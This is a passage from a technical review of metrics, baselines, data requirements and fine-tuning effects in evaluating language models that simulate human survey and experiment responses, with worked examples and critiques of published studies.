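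The spread ratio, the standard deviation of predictions divided by that of human answers, measures only one of these parts. A developer could bring the ratio to 1 by adding random noise to the predictions. An average ratio of 1 can also hide opposite errors, such as 0.5 on one item and 1.5 on another. Researchers should calculate the ratio within each item, because pooling items counts differences between item means as disagreement between people. They also have to decide how to handle items where a simulator gives everyone the same answer. Ahn and colleagues exclude these items from the median ratio and report them separately. One of their datasets had 28 such items, and a reader who saw only the median would miss these most extreme cases.

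### Which items divide people

A simulator may get the amount of disagreement wrong and still identify the items that people disagree about most. Researchers test this with the correlation between human and predicted variance. For a yes-or-no item on which a share p answers yes, the variance is p × (1 − p). It is 0 if everyone agrees and 0.25 if people split evenly.

variance correlation = Pearson correlation, across items, between human variance and predicted variance

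Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, use this score for labels on texts and give small examples of how it fails. If 20% of people answer yes and the simulator predicts 80%, the variances are identical but the simulator gets the majority answer wrong. If 40% and 50% answer yes to two items and the simulator predicts 10% and 20%, the variance correlation is 1, although the simulator greatly understates disagreement. Any two items give a correlation of 1 or −1, but the correlation can also fail to reveal this understatement across many items.

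Ni and colleagues therefore also report the average gap between predicted and human shares. This measure has a different weakness, because it can favor predictions that put items in the wrong order. If the human shares for two items are 33% and 40%, predictions of 40% and 33% are off by 7 points on average but reverse which item is more divisive. Predictions of 15% and 40% have the right order but a larger average gap of 9 points.

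### Deviations from the item mean

De-meaned R² tests individual fidelity by removing the part of each answer that everyone shares:

de-meaned R² = [correlation between (answer − human item mean) and (prediction − human item mean)]²

The correlation covers every person-item pair. For the cautious predictions, the human deviations are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the predicted ones are −1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their products add up to 4, and their squares add up to 10 and 2, so de-meaned R² is 4² ÷ (10 × 2) = 0.80. A constant guess has no variation, so its score is undefined.

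The score doesn't depend on the size of the predicted deviations, which is why the cautious predictions do so well. It also doesn't depend on their direction. The reversed predictions have a correlation of −1, which becomes a perfect 1 when squared.

This can happen by accident. Suppose five people answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a researcher predicts each person's answer with the average of the other four, which gives 3.5, 3.25, 3, 2.75 and 2.5. Leaving out a high answer lowers the average of the rest, so the predictions run in the opposite order to the answers. De-meaned R² is 1, although the method uses no information about the person being predicted. Reporting the correlation before squaring it reveals the problem, because it is −1.

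The score also depends on which mean is subtracted. Ahn and colleagues subtract the human item mean from both series, which lowers the score of a simulator that is too high on some items and too low on others. Subtracting the simulator's own item means from its answers removes that penalty, and raised the score of their main example from 4.44% to 5.70%. A pooled score can also hide large differences between items. When Ahn and colleagues scored GPT-3's answers to an election survey separately for each item, the squared correlation was 21% for political ideology and 0.05% for patriotism.

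### Why accuracy and realistic variety conflict

On the 60/30/10 road-charge item, drawing answers from the true distribution reproduces the group's spread of opinion but predicts individual responses correctly only 46% of the time, compared with 60% for always predicting "disagree".

Squared error shows the same conflict. The error of the mean predictor equals the variance of the answers, and an answer drawn independently from the correct distribution adds the same variance again:

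average squared error of a random draw = variance of human answers + variance of draws = 2 × variance of human answers

For the road charge, the error rises from 0.45 to 0.90.

Random draws also lower de-meaned R². For the two groups with opposite views on the road charge, predicting each group's mean captures 0.25 of the total variance of 0.70, a de-meaned R² of 36%. Drawing from each group's correct distribution restores the full spread but reduces de-meaned R² to about 13% (0.36 squared). Ahn and colleagues set the temperature to zero when generating predictions for one of their tests, to keep sampling noise from lowering the score.

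A single set of answers therefore can't be best on both counts unless the persona completely determines the answer. A researcher who has the model's full probability distribution can avoid the conflict by using its mean to predict individuals and the whole distribution to measure disagreement.

### When accuracy misranks models

Wang and colleagues describe three cases in which exact-match accuracy fails to identify the better of two models. Each model reports probabilities, and the researcher checks whether its most probable answer matches the single recorded answer. The table compares a perfect model, which predicts 60/30/10 for the road-charge item, with a model that gives one answer a probability of 100%. True error is the total variation distance from the human distribution, which is always 0 for the perfect model.

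| Person's recorded answer | Perfect model's top answer | Rival's only answer | Accuracy result | Rival's true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | Disagree | Disagree | Both right | 0.4 |
| Unsure | Disagree | Agree | Both wrong | 0.9 |
| Agree | Disagree | Agree | Only the rival is right | 0.9 |

The most troubling result is in the last row, where a model that is almost completely wrong about the distribution gets a higher accuracy score than the perfect model. That ranking depends on one person's answer and would reverse in a large test. Over many people with this persona, a model that always predicts "agree" would be right 10% of the time, while the perfect model's top answer would be right 60% of the time.

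The tie in the top row remains however many people are tested. A model that puts all its probability on "disagree" has the same accuracy as the perfect model, although it gives no probability to the views of 40% of the group.

Most datasets record only one answer for each persona and question, which is far too few to rank models reliably for that pair. Wang and colleagues prove that when people choose almost evenly among K options, the number of repeated answers needed to tell two closely matched models apart grows at least in proportion to K².

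Researchers can still compare models across many people by scoring the full set of probabilities. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, use two scores that reward correct probabilities on average. Log-loss is the penalty used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The Brier score is

Brier score = sum over answers of (predicted probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for the answer the person gave and 0 for the others. On the road-charge item, the perfect model has an average Brier score of 0.54. The model that is certain of "disagree" has a worse score of 0.80, so the tie is broken.

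Chen and colleagues also calculate the Wasserstein distance between a model's probabilities and one person's answer, to give partial credit for near misses. Against a single answer, the distance equals the expected absolute error, and it favors overconfidence. On the road-charge item, the perfect model scores 0.66, while the model that is certain of "disagree" gets a better score of 0.50. The Wasserstein distance tests distributional fidelity only when the model's probabilities are compared with a whole group's answers.

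### Reference points

A score is hard to interpret without others to compare it with. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* makes this point about distances between distributions, which have no natural threshold below which two distributions count as similar. An evaluation needs two kinds of baseline that a useful simulator should beat, and two estimates of the best score it could reach.

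The lowest baseline is a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability and needs no human data. *SimBench* (2025) scores a uniform guess as 0 and a perfect match to the human distribution as 100. Ten of the 45 models it covers scored below 0.

A stronger baseline gives everyone the item's average or most common answer, depending on how predictions are scored. Ziaei calculated that always choosing each question's most common answer was 52.6% accurate on a set of World Values Survey questions. Choosing the most common answer in each country was 63.2% accurate, with a spread ratio of 0. The 63.2% figure is slightly inflated because Ziaei took the most common answers from the same data used for scoring. Ahn and colleagues avoid this by dividing participants into five groups and predicting each group's answers from the other four.

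Baselines can also use demographic facts. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table from half of their survey respondents. For each person in the other half, it predicts the most common answer among people with the same demographics, or among a broader group if too few people match. They argue that a simulator's accuracy on individuals can't be interpreted without such a comparison, since the table uses the same facts as the persona.

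One simple baseline is rarely enough, because a method can do very well on one score and be useless on another. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), predicting each demographic group's average reproduces the differences between groups by construction, but removes all disagreement within them. A Gaussian copula, a statistical model fitted to human data, does better without using a language model, because it reproduces both the answer shares for each item and the correlations between items.

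These baselines use human answers to the test items, which a simulator may not have. A researcher predicting answers to a new question has no item mean to use, so a simulator could be useful there even if it scores below the baseline. The comparison is fair when someone claims that a simulator can predict individual differences, since the item mean contains no information about the person.

Even two samples from the same population differ by chance, so resampled human data show how close a simulator can reasonably get to the human distribution. Kolluri and colleagues draw 100 new samples from their participants' answers, with repeats allowed, and measure the average Wasserstein distance from the original answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, they give typical values of about 0.1 for this human reference and 0.2 for a uniform guess. A simulator that reduces the distance from 0.20 to 0.15 therefore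 cuts it by only a quarter but closes half the gap between a uniform guess and the human reference.

Another method is to compare two halves of the human data and use the distance between them as a reference. For a questionnaire on belief in a just world, *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reports a distance of 0.05 between halves and an average distance of 0.19 between simulated and human answers across the model settings tested. Small samples differ more by chance, so the human reference and the simulator should use similar numbers of people.

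The best possible score for predicting individual answers depends on how consistently people answer. If a person's deviation from the average consists of a stable part and random noise, the correlation between their deviations on two occasions equals the stable part's share of the variance. Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.612 in their repeated survey, so the retest ceiling for de-meaned R² is 61.2%. Predicting from the person's own earlier answer would score only about 37%, the square of 0.612, because that answer also contains noise.

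The ceiling varies with the questions. In the same survey, it was about 75% for people's own support for policies and about 53% for their estimates of public support for those policies. The ceiling also assumes that nobody could predict the temporary changes.

Comparing a simulator's accuracy with human consistency can mislead if the comparison leaves out the item-mean baseline. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of an earlier evaluation, people reproduced their own answers with an accuracy of 81.6 out of 100. Predicting the item mean for everyone scored 75.6, or 92.6% of human consistency. A simulator could therefore be "90% as accurate as people themselves" without using any information about individuals.

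### What published studies leave out

The 52 empirical papers in Ahn and colleagues' review all supported the use of simulators. They belong to a larger set of 77 papers posted or published since January 2023. None of the six that tested individual predictions reported an item-mean baseline or an equivalent. These six relied on averages such as MAE, exact match and normalized accuracy, on which a constant prediction can score well.

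Two of the six compared their simulators with how consistently participants answered on a retest. Another excluded majority-answer baselines because these require human answers to the test questions.

Eleven papers reported a test of distributions, but not all of them compared the answers that people and models gave. One measured the similarity of numerical representations of text. Another reported a similarity of up to 0.92 after converting the model's written replies into ratings, but only 0.26 to 0.46 when the model gave ratings directly.

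Ahn and colleagues' counts depend on a strict rule that a paper tests individual fidelity only if it scores each participant across several answers. They therefore classed Kolluri and colleagues' work as distributional, even though it also reports individual accuracy. They added several papers by hand after their search and don't present the collection as representative of the field. They also didn't count how many of the 77 papers omit a uniform guess, resampled human data or a retest ceiling as reference points.

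## How much data to collect and what to hold out

A developer can enlarge a dataset for training and testing a simulator by having more people answer the same items, adding items, or adding whole studies or surveys. Kolluri and colleagues' SocSci210 dataset contains 2.9 million responses to 5,998 combinations of a question and an experimental condition. That is about 480 responses per combination, which is plenty to estimate the average and spread of the answers. But the responses come from only 210 experiments, so the dataset is a much smaller sample of topics and study designs.

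### How many people should answer each item

The number of people per item determines how well a researcher can know the human spread. For normally distributed answers from n people, the standard error of the standard deviation, as a fraction of the true value, is about

1 / √(2(n − 1))

| People per item | Standard error of the standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 35% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 25 | 14% |
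| 50 | 10% |
| 200 | 5% |

If the true standard deviation is 1, an estimate from five raters could easily be 0.65 or 1.35. A simulator with the right spread would then appear to have a spread ratio of 1.54 or 0.74 rather than 1.

The formula is too optimistic for items where a few people disagree with nearly everyone else. If 5% of the population dissents, five raters will all agree 77% of the time, giving an estimated spread of zero. Even 50 raters will include no dissenters 8% of the time.

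Averaging over many items removes most of this noise. With 100 items and five raters each, the standard error of the average spread falls to about 3.5%. A small bias remains, because the standard deviation of five normally distributed answers is on average 6% too low. Researchers can avoid the bias by comparing variances, as long as they divide by n − 1 when calculating them.

Training can work with fewer people per item than testing needs, because a model learns from similar items together. A model could learn how much people usually disagree about taxes from a thousand tax questions with five answers each, but five answers are too few to check whether its predicted spread is right for any one question.

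Comparing two simulators also takes more raters than most test sets have. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulated data to study when a difference between two models becomes statistically significant. With 1,000 items and mean absolute error (MAE) as the score, significance required at least 25 raters per item, and more if the models were closely matched. For a fixed total number of ratings, adding raters helped more than adding items when the score was MAE or the Wasserstein distance. Adding items helped more when the score was based on which model won on more items.

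Raters also have habits, such as being strict about everything, so 50 ratings from ten people contain less information than 50 ratings from 50 people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for these habits raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on DICES, a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. On a set of toxicity ratings, the number rose from 9 to 20.

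*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures a simulator's accuracy by the number of random respondents who would give an equally accurate estimate. If V is the average variance of one person's answer, the answer shares from n random respondents have an average squared error of V/n. A simulator with an average squared error of G is therefore worth V/G respondents. On 961 questions from older surveys, sixteen general-purpose models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents. Combining the best of them with 100 real respondents would give an estimate about as accurate as one from 123 respondents.

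That average hides large differences between questions. The worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, and a test with 20 questions has a 12% chance of including none of them.

### SocSci210 and the Socrates models

The experiments in SocSci210 come from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a US program that runs researchers' studies on nationally representative samples. The average study has about 1,900 participants. Kolluri and colleagues built an AI agent that read each study's materials and wrote code to convert its data into personas, conditions, questions and answers. The agent succeeded with 210 of 321 studies, but success only meant that the code ran without errors and produced some output, so the agent could mix up two conditions or reverse an answer scale and still pass.

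Kolluri and colleagues trained on 170 of the experiments and tested on the other 40. They fine-tuned two open models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and named the resulting models Socrates. Besides supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO), they tried SFT with reasoning. For this, they gave GPT-4o-mini each participant's real answer, had it write a short explanation leading up to that answer, and trained the model to produce the explanation before the answer.

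The table shows results for the 40 unseen studies, where higher accuracy and a lower Wasserstein distance are better.

| Method | Accuracy | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 61.2% | 0.203 |
| Qwen-14B, plain prompt | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| Qwen-14B, prompted to reason first | 72.7% | 0.166 |
| Qwen-14B after SFT | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| Qwen-14B after SFT with reasoning | 67.6% | 0.164 |
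| Qwen-14B after DPO | 74.0% | 0.181 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with five people's answers to a similar question | 73.2% | 0.161 |
| Resampled human answers | – | 0.125 |

SFT gave the best distributions but lowered individual accuracy, while DPO raised it slightly. Kolluri and colleagues attribute the drop to the spread of the answers. GPT-4o's answers clustered around the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 0.154, compared with 0.192 for people and 0.195 for the Llama model after SFT. These figures appear to pool all the items, so they don't show whether the spread was right for each item.

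The headline improvement of 26% is relative to a weak baseline, the Qwen model with a plain prompt, which matched human distributions no better than a uniform guess. Prompting the same model to reason before answering achieved 72% of SFT's improvement without any training. SFT's distance from the human distributions was 9% lower than that of the reasoning prompt and 6% lower than that of GPT-4o with examples. Each score comes from a single run, so these small differences are uncertain.

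### More people, more questions or more studies

Kolluri and colleagues also measured how much data from each study the models needed. They set aside half the participants in the 170 training studies for testing, then trained on between 1% and 50% of all participants. The learning curves flattened at about 10%, or roughly 190 people in an average study. With that much data, DPO had raised accuracy for new participants in the same studies from 71% to 75%.

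This result concerns only the number of people per item. Every training set in the comparison drew on the same 170 studies, so the curves can't show the effect of adding studies. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that their models were too small to benefit from more participants.

Later work on psychology experiments makes that explanation unlikely for new people in familiar studies. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained models on Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They started with a sixteenth of the data and doubled it four times, keeping all 160 experiments in every subset. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the successive doublings lowered the cross-entropy on new participants by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. When both models were trained on all the data, the cross-entropy of a 0.6-billion-parameter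 model was only 0.019 higher.

Model size mattered much more on 18 experiments that were absent from training than on new participants. Eight models had cross-entropies between 0.509 and 0.537 on new participants, but between 0.788 and 1.033 on the new experiments. All 14 of Oh and Gobet's fine-tuned models beat the best untuned model on new participants, but only three beat it on new experiments. More participants of the same kind would therefore add little, while a wider range of experiments might add a lot.

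Suh and colleagues varied the amount of survey data. Training on a random quarter of their examples gave 72% to 78% of the full improvement on OpinionQA, and the models kept improving slowly with more data. Their trend line for Mistral-7B, a small open model, implies that each doubling of the data reduces the Wasserstein distance by about 7%. They estimate that lowering the distance from 0.096 to 0.07 would take 25 times as much data, or about 80,000 questions.

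Suh and colleagues' curve may understate the value of new questions. Each training example combines a question with one of 22 groups, and they don't specify whether they sampled questions or examples. If they sampled examples, a random quarter would still include at least one group's answers to 99.8% of the questions, so the smaller training sets would have had fewer groups per question but almost as many questions.

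Adding studies is difficult because researchers rarely publish the answers of individual participants. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) instead generated artificial answers for each condition of 63 published experiments, matching the published mean, standard deviation and treatment effect. They trained a model called Chiron on these answers and tested it on 15 other experiments, where it predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 38 of 42 cases. For 25 effects from eight of the studies, Chiron's average error in Cohen's d (the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of the answers) was 0.224, compared with 1.254 to 3.895 for leading general-purpose models.

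Published summaries limit this method because distributions with the same mean and standard deviation can have very different shapes, and invented respondents provide no evidence about which kinds of people gave which answers. The test also covers only 15 experiments, and the effect-size comparison covers only eight of them.

### From new people to new surveys

A held-out test is easier when the training data contain answers to similar questions from similar people. The easiest test is to predict new participants' answers in an experiment that is already in the training data, because the model has trained on other people's answers to the same questions. The table gives Wasserstein distances for harder tests. The first three rows are Kolluri and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, and the last two are Suh and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B.

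| What is new in the test | Uniform guess | Before training | After training | Resampled human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in a familiar experiment | 0.180 | 0.219 | 0.077 | 0.090 |
| Outcome questions in a familiar experiment | 0.165 | 0.224 | 0.125 | 0.086 |
| Whole experiments | 0.203 | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| Survey waves from the same institution | 0.178 | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
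| A survey from another institution | 0.208 | 0.206 | 0.121 | 0.033 |

In the experiments, training reduced the distance by 65% for new conditions, 44% for new outcome questions and 30% for new studies. New conditions are easy partly because the model has seen answers to the same question under other conditions. If the treatments have small effects, copying those answers would give a good prediction, but Kolluri and colleagues don't report that baseline.

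The model scores better on new conditions than resampled human answers do, which Kolluri and colleagues take to mean that it is as close to the human answers as another human sample would be. But the distances they report for resampled answers are surprisingly large. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between n answers and a resample of them can't exceed 0.5/√n, which is about 0.02 for 480 answers. An average of 0.125 would require typical groups of 16 people or fewer. A model that matches these distances may still be much less accurate than a large human sample.

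In Suh and colleagues' tests on new questions, switching to another institution's survey made little difference. Training closed about half of the gap between a uniform guess and resampled human answers in both tests. Both surveys cover US adults, so the result may not extend to other populations.

Predictions of individual differences generalized to held-out studies much less well than predictions of distributions. When Ahn and colleagues re-scored a Socrates model on deviations from the item mean, its de-meaned R² was 7.57% for studies in the training set and 0.73% for held-out studies.

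Test questions that nearly duplicate training questions can make a test easier than it looks. Suh and colleagues compared numerical representations of their training and test questions, then inspected the most similar pairs by hand to set a similarity threshold that would catch identical questions. Related questions can also leak information. Bang and colleagues gave models real results from other questions in the same survey. The number of respondents the strongest models were worth rose more than fivefold when those questions included one from the same battery, such as a favorability rating of another politician. For questions without such a match, that number rose only 28% to 41% for four strong models.

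Repeated questions are an even bigger problem. In the same study, a question's result from a poll a few weeks earlier was as informative as a sample of 286 respondents, and far more informative than the predictions of any model without access to it. To test predictions for new questions, a developer should therefore hold out whole batteries and every earlier wave of the test questions.

### New countries and the country-swap control

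In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao and colleagues tested seven models separately on new countries and on new questions. They trained the models on the share of people who chose each answer in the World Values Survey, using 150 questions and 46 countries. The test questions were about politics, and the test countries included eight in Africa.

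They also ran a control in which they replaced the country in each test prompt with another chosen at random. If a model's predictions remain nearly as accurate, it has mainly learned how people in general answer such questions. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, so higher is better.

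| Test | Before training | After training, random country | After training, correct country |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, familiar countries | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| Familiar questions, African countries | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| New questions, African countries | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |

For this model, new questions were much harder than new countries, and changing both was no harder than changing the questions alone. The other Llama model and two Vicuna models showed the same pattern. For three models based on Qwen, the difference almost disappeared, although Cao and colleagues describe new questions as harder for every model.

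Predicting answers for a new country is easier because the model has seen how other countries answered the same question. Bang and colleagues found that using another population's real answer as the prediction was worth 10 respondents, compared with 4 for a uniform guess and 6 to 8 for the five open models they tested. Cao and colleagues report a low score for a similar baseline, the average answer across the training countries, so the two findings differ on how strong such baselines are.

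Most of the improvement from training remained when a random country replaced the correct one. Averaged over all seven models and five tests, the score was 0.707 before training, 0.789 after training with a random country and 0.816 with the correct one. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from a general prior over answers, and the rest depended on naming the right country. Cao and colleagues report an average drop of 16.7% from the swap, but the drop is about 3% when calculated from the scores in their table.

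The trained models still used the country name, and used it more than before training. Suh and colleagues found a similar effect for education groups in the United States. When they compared their model's prediction for one group with the real answers of another, the error grew with the difference in education, as the difference between real groups' answers does. This held even for education levels absent from training, while the untuned model showed no such pattern.

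### When the training sample is the best competitor

A researcher who has already surveyed some people about a question can use their answers as the estimate. In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2025) treat this as the baseline that fine-tuning has to beat. They took 20 questions from each of five large surveys and trained on random samples of 1,000 to 4,000 respondents to predict how each demographic group answered in the full survey. The full surveys had between about 2,400 and 92,000 respondents per question.

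Ordinary fine-tuning on answer shares did about as well as the sample itself. The average Wasserstein distance (lower is better) was 0.135 for the sample, 0.121 for a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and 0.139 for a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B.

Huang and colleagues' own method, Distribution Shift Alignment, adds a second training stage that uses large groups to improve predictions for small ones. Suppose many older women in cities answered a question, but few in rural areas did. The method estimates how answers shift between city and countryside by comparing all pairs of groups that differ only in location. It then applies that shift to the model's prediction for the city women and trains the model to predict the result for the rural women.

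The method reduced the distance to 0.106 for Qwen3-4B and 0.113 for Llama-3-8B. For 94% to 99% of groups, its predictions were closer to the full survey than the sample was, compared with 48% to 63% for ordinary fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues estimate that the method needs 53% to 69% fewer respondents to reach similar accuracy.

The mathematical justification assumes that each background characteristic affects answers independently of the others. This is often untrue, although the method worked on real surveys where characteristics are correlated. The comparison leaves out multilevel regression, a standard statistical method that also uses large groups to improve estimates for small ones, so it is unclear how much of the saving requires a language model.

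Huang and colleagues also report better predictions for entirely new questions, using Cao and colleagues' data. Part of that comparison is unreliable because the scores they list for ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B are identical to those Cao and colleagues published for two different Qwen models. In the Llama-3-8B comparison, which doesn't have this problem, the distance on new questions fell from 0.081 to 0.064.

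The benefit on questions with existing answers depends on sample size. As Huang and colleagues added respondents, the differences between the methods and the raw sample became marginal.

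## How fine-tuning narrows the spread of answers

The general training that turns a language model into a chatbot can make a simulator's answers too similar, and so can further training on survey answers. Ziaei measured both effects using the World Values Survey.

### The World Values Survey test

The test uses 10,000 respondent-question pairs from 12 countries. Each persona is about 60 words long. It gives the respondent's age, sex, country and religion, and describes how traditional their values are, how much they trust other people and how active they are in their community.

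The six test questions cover the importance of family, confidence in the government, confidence in religious institutions, whether men make better political leaders, whether homosexuality is justifiable, and whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. Another 15 questions, on subjects such as happiness, health, divorce and trust in neighbors, supplied the training data.

Ziaei tested eleven models without survey training and five with it. Each model gave one whole number per respondent, at a temperature of zero. The spread ratio is an average over 71 country-question pairs, because the British survey left out the question on wife-beating.

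### General post-training and survey training

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict ordinary text. To see its effect, Ziaei compared Llama 3.1 70B before any post-training with three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open chatbot that the research institute Ai2 built from the Llama model. The last row of the table shows the second Tulu version after direct preference optimization (DPO) on 100,000 pairs of survey answers. Wasserstein distances are in points on the answer scale.

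| Model | Accuracy | Wasserstein distance | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, no post-training | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 51.2% | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO, then survey training | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Most of the narrowing happened before survey training, which produced nearly all of the gain in accuracy. The first stage of general post-training halved the spread and raised accuracy by less than one point, and the later stages barely changed either. Survey training then raised accuracy by 8.2 points and lowered the spread ratio from 0.64 to 0.50.

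The halving may be partly due to a change in the prompt. Llama received the persona and question as plain text to complete, while the Tulu models received them as a chat message with an instruction to play the respondent. Some of Llama's extra variety was also unrealistic. Its answers varied more than people's did, and its average error was 1.12 points, compared with 0.93 for the first Tulu version.

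A smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B, also became more accurate and less varied when Ziaei trained it on survey answers with SFT or DPO:

| Qwen 3.5 9B | Accuracy | Wasserstein distance | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before survey training | 38.4% | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| SFT | 52.9% | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| DPO | 53.0% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the respondent's own answer | 38.6% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
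| Reinforcement learning, reward for popular answers | 47.5% | 0.84 | 0.21 |

The gains in accuracy look less impressive beside two baselines. Guessing each question's most common answer is right 52.6% of the time, and guessing its most common answer in each country is right 63.2% of the time. Ziaei states that every model falls between these two figures, but 12 of the 16 score below the lower one. After 100,000 training examples, Qwen was barely more accurate than the first baseline.

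About nine tenths of Qwen's improvement with DPO came from the two questions with ten-point scales. Its accuracy rose from 10% to 48% on the homosexuality question and from 19% to 63% on the wife-beating question. On the other four questions, it rose by about two percentage points on average. Much of what Qwen learned may therefore be which end of those two scales people tend to choose.

The personas also leak some information about the answers, because they describe each respondent's values using indices that the survey's researchers calculate partly from the questions on homosexuality and male political leaders. Without those two questions, survey training had smaller effects in the same direction. It raised Tulu's accuracy by 5.5 points rather than 8.2 and lowered its spread ratio from 0.50 to 0.43.

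### Closer to the human distribution, but narrower

The Wasserstein distance fell in every SFT and DPO run because the predicted averages improved, even though the spread ratio also fell. Suppose five people answer 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. Predictions of 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5 have the right spread but a distance of 2 points. Predicting 2 for everyone removes all the variation but cuts the distance to 0.8.

The survey-trained Tulu, the most accurate model, has a Wasserstein distance of 0.55 from the human distribution, the second lowest of the 16 models. Llama without any post-training has the lowest, 0.52, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The Qwen model rewarded for popular answers has a much narrower spread than Tulu. These results don't support Ziaei's claim that Tulu is the least faithful to the human distribution.

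### Nigeria, Britain and the question on wife-beating

The survey-trained Tulu model kept far more of the spread in some countries than in others. The table compares its spread ratio in six countries with that of a perfect mean predictor given the same personas.

| Country | Accuracy | Spread ratio | Perfect mean predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 53.5% | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| United States | 53.1% | 0.73 | 0.41 |
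| China | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Kenya | 51.7% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Nigeria | 60.9% | 0.11 | 0.31 |

Britain's figure is misleadingly high because its average leaves out the wife-beating question. The model gave everyone the same answer to that question, so every other country's average includes a zero for it. Including a zero for Britain would lower its ratio to about 0.73, in line with the 0.70 to 0.79 of the other four Western countries in the test.

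The gap in spread between Western and other countries is still large, and it opened during general post-training. Llama's spread ratio was 1.21 in the Western countries and 1.22 in the others. After Tulu's first stage the ratios were 0.81 and 0.43, and after survey training they were 0.76 and 0.33. But the gap never exceeded 0.08 in the Qwen models that Ziaei trained with SFT, DPO or a reward for the respondent's own answer, so fine-tuning does not always produce a large gap.

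Ziaei suggests that models may have seen less text from the countries with the narrowest predictions, but did not measure this. Greater agreement within those countries could also contribute. If most Nigerian personas give the same answer, a model that predicts that answer for nearly all of them will be accurate, and the model was indeed more accurate for Nigeria than for Britain. But agreement can't be the whole explanation, because the predictions for Kenya were narrow and relatively inaccurate.

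On the wife-beating question, the model answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents. It was right 79% of the time, so about 79% of them must have given that answer. In Kenya, the average was 3.44 on the ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2.95, so the model missed both the higher average and the wide disagreement there.

Ziaei concludes that the model learned the socially desirable answer. That answer was also the most common one, so this question can't show whether the model prefers socially desirable answers or common ones. Survey training doesn't always make answers this uniform, since Qwen's spread ratio on this question was 1.02 after DPO, and GPT-4o gave everyone the same answer without any survey training.

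Results from other datasets also support the idea that models avoid socially unacceptable answers. Even the best models in *SimBench*, a benchmark that combines 20 datasets, often did worse than a uniform guess on questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies.

### What temperature zero can and cannot show

At temperature zero, the spread ratio measures only how much a model's top answer varies across personas, so even a model with realistic probabilities can give the same answer for every persona.

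To check for this, Ziaei also sampled answers from the two DPO models at higher temperatures. At temperature 1, where sampling follows the model's own probabilities, only 3.7% of Tulu's answers differed from those at temperature zero, and its spread ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. For Qwen, 7.1% of answers changed and the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65. The Wasserstein distance stayed essentially the same for both.

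These figures also indicate how certain the models were. If 3.7% of random draws differ from the top answer, the model gives its top answer an average probability of about 96%. Tulu's top answer was right only 58% of the time, so the model was badly overconfident. DPO with these settings pushes probabilities towards one answer, as expected from the calculation of its optimum.

Ziaei did not run the sweep on the SFT model or on Tulu before survey training, so the sweep does not show whether SFT on survey answers has the same effect. SFT rewards correct probabilities, so the SFT model may have learned a realistic distribution that disappears at temperature zero. Comparing these models at temperature 1 would show how much of the overconfidence came from each training stage.

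The comparison with a perfect mean predictor, whose spread ratio would average 0.31, is also hard to interpret. The model's ratio is higher than the predictor's in nine countries and lower in three (Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya). Ziaei takes the three low results to mean that the model does not capture differences that are evident from the personas.

But a model that gives its most probable answer can fall below that floor. On the wife-beating question, average answers differ enough between personas to give a mean predictor a ratio of 0.29. If "never" is the most common answer for every persona, a perfect mode predictor has a ratio of 0. Results above the floor are also ambiguous, because they could reflect real differences in the most common answer or differences that exist only in the model's output. A floor calculated for a perfect mode predictor would be a better comparison.

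Six questions are also too few to establish how much narrowing to expect on a new one. The survey-trained Tulu's spread ratio ranged from 0 on wife-beating to 0.97 on confidence in religious institutions. The confidence intervals were computed by resampling the 71 combinations of country and question, which treats the same question in 12 countries as 12 separate pieces of evidence. None of the test questions is about economics.

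### Two attempts with reinforcement learning

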